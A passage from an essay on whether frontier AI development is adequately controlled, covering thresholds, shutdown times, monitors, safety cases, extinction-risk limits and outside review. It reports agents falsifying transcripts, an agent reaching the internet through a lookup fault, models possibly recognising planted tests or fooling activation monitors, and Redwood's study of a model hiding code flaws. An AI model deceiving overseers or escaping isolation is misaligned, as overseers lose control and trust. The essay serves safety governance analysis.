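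Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary failure of computer security, and that OpenAI would have avoided most of it by using the monitoring it already had. That is largely true of what happened in July. But their position then depends on companies applying known precautions consistently, and three well-resourced organisations failed to do so in the same few months.

Resilience also depends on having time to learn from one failure before a worse one happens. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to start a review two days later, which found break-ins that might otherwise have stayed hidden. AISI's agents began acting against real people on 25 July, four days after the disclosure, in tests that still had open internet access and no live monitoring. AISI later admitted it had judged this trade-off acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough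 as models improved.

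## What adequate control of advanced AI would require

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all failed to apply precautions they already knew about, so it is not enough for a developer to say that it knows how to be careful. A claim that a frontier model is under control needs evidence that other people can check, and the five premises show what kind of evidence is needed.

| Premise | What a developer would have to show |
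|---|---|
| Understanding | The person who approves the model understands the case for approving it |
| Prediction | Limits fixed in advance, and measurements that give warning before the model reaches them |
| Control | Enough time to act, and safeguards that work without the model's cooperation |
| Small residual risk | A stated limit on the risk, and reasons to think the model is below it |
| Entitlement | Review by outsiders, and a say for the people exposed |

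Developers have done most about Control and least about stating a limit on risk.

### Limits and warnings

If developers choose a limit after seeing the results, they can choose one the model already meets. NASA did something similar when it loosened its rules on cracked blades and falling foam. Many AI developers therefore set "capability thresholds" in advance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development too.

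Developers can still change the thresholds later. In August 2026, as a model approached the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI said its safety rules were out of date and that it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Updating old rules may well be sensible, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Unless a developer publishes its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has improved its rules or weakened them.

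A threshold also needs a measurement that changes before the danger arrives. Fermi had a number that fell to zero at the critical point, so he could see how close he was to that point. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common limits and show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass one. It suggested basing the limits on "perplexity" and other tests.

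Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and equals e raised to the power of the model's loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which is the same uncertainty about the next word as a choice among 7.4 equally likely words. Since developers can forecast loss before training, they could also forecast when a model would cross a limit on perplexity.

But there is no theory for determining which perplexity is dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so two models with the same perplexity could have very different abilities. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published. The company's other suggestion, to base the first limit on whether people can still monitor the model, is more promising. OpenAI finds monitoring harder as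 models improve, and such a limit would at least stop developers from continuing after they had lost their main source of warnings.

### Time to act

OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to issue a severe alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff then begin a half-hour check of the alert. In November OpenAI said that a central "control room" can stop research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

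In the slowest case, the whole process takes just over an hour, and the shutdown itself accounts for about 1% of that time, so a faster switch would hardly help. In that hour, the number of agents taking part in an attack would grow fourfold if it doubled every 30 minutes, or about 4,000-fold if it doubled every five minutes.

The process would be faster if the system could stop without waiting for a person. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes guidelines under which OpenAI would automatically pause a training run if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. False alarms would then interrupt some harmless work. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is substantial but manageable for a company of that size.

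None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

### Safeguards that do not need the model's cooperation

Training a model to behave well is a safeguard only as long as the training works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company cannot yet fully rely on such training during research. OpenAI therefore trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

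The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI has also recommended keeping records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter. Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts in July, so this precaution deals with a problem that has already occurred.

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought depends partly on what the model includes in it. OpenAI also uses programs that inspect the model's activations for each word or part of a word it produces. A model probably has less control over its activations than over its words, though researchers have found ways to fool such programs.

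Redwood Research tested a more pessimistic approach in 2023. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a strong model was trying to hide flaws in the programs it wrote. They had a weaker but more trusted model pick out the most suspicious programs for people to check. This caught most of the flaws even though people could check only a few programs. The method becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the two models grows, because the weaker one can no longer follow what the stronger one is doing.

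Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This may be the only way to keep up, but a model that resembles the one it monitors may share its weaknesses. Knight and Leveson found that 27 versions of one program often failed on the same inputs even though their programmers had worked separately, and similar AI models may be even less independent.

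### How people build and attack a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since adopted it. A safety case is often drawn as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, the supporting arguments below it, and the evidence at the bottom.

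For an AI training run, the main claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. A simple case could support it with three smaller claims:

- The model has no route to the internet. The evidence is that red teams looked for one and failed.
- If a route opens, monitors will notice the model using it. The evidence is that they caught most of the planted examples of misbehaviour.
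- Staff can stop the run before the model does any damage. The evidence comes from timed drills.

Critics then look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or might not follow from the evidence. The first claim would have failed on 20 September, when the OpenAI agent got onto the internet through a fault in the system that looks up web addresses. The second might fail if the model recognises planted examples as tests. If the monitors run on the same computers as the model, one break-in could defeat all three. The developer has to answer each defeater, change the system or withdraw the claim.

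Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Most safety cases for AI justify a finished model by showing that tests found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. They also criticise a published AI safety case for supporting its claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with test results, without an argument connecting the two.

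They warn that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that approves what people have already decided. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard, although its makers and the Ministry of Defence had recently produced a safety case. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for over 30 years.

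Greenblatt similarly thinks that writing a safety case for AI harms people's reasoning, and that developers would do better to collect evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper case collects evidence about risks from the start of development. That is a fair description of good practice, but developers under pressure to release a model will find it easier to write a case without doing this.

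In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. 卜 lists several checks in the guidelines:

- Someone outside the team that wrote the case writes a dissenting report, and the team has to answer it.
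- Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- If somebody finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the affected runs pause.
- Auditors get enough access to verify the case.

This meets part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism, because the argument starts before the model is finished. The dissenting report also makes someone responsible for looking for defeaters. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI.

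A dissenting report is useful only if its writer feels free to be blunt. In their October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that OpenAI had fired them a week earlier, in a way that had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. This is their side of the dispute, but staff who believed it would have reason to keep their objections mild.

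### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A sound safety case does little good if the person who acts on it hasn't understood it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of experts recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, says that months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that tests were poorly monitored. The executives did not act on the warning and replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible.

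In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed a way to check this. They say a decision-maker needs to understand four things: the safety case, the system in the setting where people will use it, the decision and what follows if it is wrong, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The fourth matters because someone could fully understand the first three and still be answering the wrong question.

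For each of the four, the decision-maker has to show five abilities:

- Reason: trace how the conclusion follows from the evidence.
- Explain: put the argument into their own words.
- Predict: say how the case would change if, for example, one piece of evidence turned out to be weak.
- Challenge: find plausible defeaters.
- Revise: say how the case would have to change to support the decision.

Adequate control would also require decision-makers to list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. They could defer to experts, but would have to explain why they trust them. A chief executive who does not know how a particular test works might still be able to say what would happen if the test were wrong.

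The team spent 12 weeks trying the method on two examples. In the first, an imaginary robot maker called RobotCorp wanted to use an AI model to write its software. The team hoped to reuse a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly working against its users. But that case covered use within Google, under Google's oversight, and seemed to count only harm above $1 billion as severe, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team could not make the case for general use of the model, so they narrowed the proposal to product developers, added safeguards, and finally changed the decision from using the model to funding more work on its controls.

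This is the most persuasive result in the study, because checking its understanding led the team to a more cautious decision. For the second example, the team sketched how the method would apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That argument is about a whole class of future systems, so it depends more on theory and indirect evidence. The team could still identify which steps had less support.

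Barrett and colleagues designed tests of the five abilities but never gave them to anyone. Team members played the expert and the decision-maker, and the method's inventor took part in the study. The study therefore shows that people can apply the method, but not that passing the tests leads to better decisions. Barrett and colleagues also do not settle how far a chief executive can rely on a technical director who relies on a head of research, who in turn relies on safety engineers.

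### Why developers set capability thresholds instead of risk limits

Stelling and colleagues, who mostly work at the research group SaferAI, scored the written safety policies of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that followed the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

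All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None stated a limit that combined probability with severity. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what chance of it would be too high. The scores measure what companies had written down by 2025, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. Several have changed their policies since.

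Capability thresholds are much more common than risk thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every policy it studied in 2024 used them. Developers can test whether a model solves a hard hacking problem, but they can't directly test how likely it is that someone will use the model to kill thousands of people.

Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 1 in 1,000. If a new model makes each group five times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to about 1 in 200. Tests on the model can at best measure the factor of five. The risk also depends on how many groups there are and how capable they were already. Ten of the 12 developers scored 10% or less on keeping track of such outside factors.

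Developers can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to show that the remaining risk is small. To show that, they would have to connect each threshold and its safeguards to a stated risk limit, and Stelling and colleagues found that none had done so. They also criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for clauses that let the companies judge risk relative to competitors. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival with weaker ones had already created the danger, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If every company reasoned this way, the total risk could grow without any company considering itself responsible.

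The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, goes further than most of these policies. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to do the following for the most serious risks, including loss of control:

- Define measurable risk tiers, normally based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached.
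- Justify why staying within the chosen tiers makes the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin.
- Continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risks are acceptable.
- Bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

The Code does not set an acceptable probability of disaster. Each developer chooses its own criteria, although regulators can question them. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as breaking the policy. A company that fears a fine may therefore prefer to promise little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both laws. It covers models released to customers and, in some cases, internal models that might bypass oversight.

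### What a limit would mean for extinction

A person's yearly risk from an accident is the probability of the accident multiplied by the chance that it would kill that person:

individual risk = P(accident) × P(death | accident)

If a chemical plant exploded once every 200 years on average, and each explosion killed one in 50 of its neighbours, each neighbour's risk of death would be 1/200 × 1/50, or 1 in 10,000 a year. That is Britain's upper limit for the public. If an accident would kill everyone, each person's risk equals the probability of the accident, so the British limit would cap the probability of extinction at 1 in 10,000 a year.

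This is a lenient standard, since it allows 830,000 expected deaths a year in a world of 8.3 billion people. HSE has a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. If that limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the cap on extinction would be about 1 in 830 billion a year. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested 1 in 100 million. Even the lenient limit would have to cover all developers together, since each person is exposed to all of them. Five companies with equal shares would each get 1 in 50,000.

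To compare the cap with a forecast that gives a probability P over T years, the forecast has to become a yearly average:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

| Who | Forecast | Yearly average | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | 0.5 |
| AI specialists in the same study | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 4 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% within 100 years | 1 in 1,950 | 5 |
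| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | Over 10% within a decade | Over 1 in 95 | Over 100 |

The first three rows give medians. The 2023 survey also counted permanent disempowerment, so its figure for extinction alone would be lower. Only the estimate from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, is below the limit. But they may be underestimating AI, since they gave about a 2% chance that it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. The averages also spread the risk evenly over time. If most of the risk falls in the few years when AI first overtakes people, it would be far above the limit in those years and far below it in others.

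These figures are all opinions, and none comes from a calculation others could check. In 2025 Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that developers calculate the probability of losing control of advanced AI. They called this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, who had let Fermi build his reactor in Chicago. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance that it would destroy the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later wrote that there had never been any such chance.

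Tegmark's group modelled the oversight of AI as a contest and gave the overseer and the AI ratings like those of chess players. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to take about 91% of the points. Overseers rated 400 points below the AI succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and less than 14% of the time in three other games. The group estimated that the Compton constant, the probability that a race to build AI as capable as people ends in loss of control, is above 90%.

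These simple games are limited evidence about the fate of the world, and the 90% figure depends heavily on assumptions about how developers would behave in a race. The proposal does not depend on that figure. If a developer published its own calculation, critics could challenge specific steps, and large differences between companies' results would show that some of them must be wrong.

### Review by outsiders

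On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to check, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

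These are good terms for a voluntary arrangement. But thezvi argues that they fall short of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Peer review in the American nuclear industry had stronger backing, from insurers and a government regulator.

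AI developers have begun to ask for their own regulator. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. The company's later proposal for common limits leaves open who would enforce them.

Expert reviewers can say how large a risk is, but they have no more authority to accept it for everyone else than Groves's panel had in 1942. OpenAI accepts that society should decide how far AI may surpass people, yet Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that any developer had asked outsiders how much risk it should take. A legislature could set the limit after a public debate, as Östhammar's council did for nuclear waste. But people in other countries would have no vote, so a national law could only partly establish Entitlement for a risk to everyone.

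### Objections to such a standard

A limit on extinction risk from AI can be useful if developers can use a bounding argument to show that they meet it, for example that a model is too weak to keep running outside its developer's computers. They can't rely on a track record, because by the rule of three, showing a yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without an extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no theory to calculate from. But the same ignorance prevents developers from claiming that the risk is small. When nobody can offer a bounding argument, nobody knows whether the model meets the limit.

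Critics therefore say that the standard is a ban under another name. They are right for now about AI that might be able to escape human control, since nobody can show that the risk of building it is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Most present uses of AI would still be allowed, because a developer could argue that a coding assistant or a translation program cannot kill everyone. Even the British upper limit has exceptions, so a government could decide that the benefits of advanced AI justify an exception, but it would have to say so openly and defend the decision.

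Delay could also lead to deaths, because advanced AI might speed up the search for cures. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, or 0.07% of the people alive. On a simple count of lives, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Someone who accepts the forecasts of AI specialists may well think a year of safety research could do that, but anyone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would have to believe that it would remove nearly a fifth of the risk. The count assumes that developers would use the time well, and it leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for delay.

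A pause by one careful company might not protect people if a careless one goes on. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of its pause this autumn, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. This is a strong argument against relying on one company's restraint, and a good reason to want the same rules for all of them. Competition does not make the risk more acceptable to the people exposed, who face the same danger whichever company wins.

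Critics of nuclear regulation add that strict safety rules can lead to more deaths. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from accidents and air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03. If regulators made reactors so expensive that companies burned coal instead, the rules led to many deaths, though people disagree about how much of the expense was due to regulation. Regulators considering a strict rule for AI should likewise consider what people would do instead. If people went on using today's models, they would mostly lose the benefits of more advanced ones. If development moved to secret projects or to countries with no rules, the rule could make everyone less safe, as the switch to coal did.

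The comparison with nuclear power also has limits. Unlike a reactor, an AI system may be able to recognise inspectors, and it can be copied onto another computer. Reactor engineers know which physical process they have to control, whereas AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models, and that scientists disagree about much of what should replace them. Feakins and colleagues expect that some of the best tools of safety engineering, such as mathematical proof, will be hard to apply to neural networks.

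These are good reasons not to copy nuclear rules into AI law. They count less against the requirements, which came from the five premises and would apply just as well to a dam or a drug. Most of the differences make AI harder to control than a reactor, though a few make it easier. Developers can run the same test on thousands of copies of a model and return to an earlier version if training goes wrong. As long as no copy has escaped, pausing an AI is also safer than shutting down the reactors at Fukushima was, because a model that has stopped running needs no cooling.
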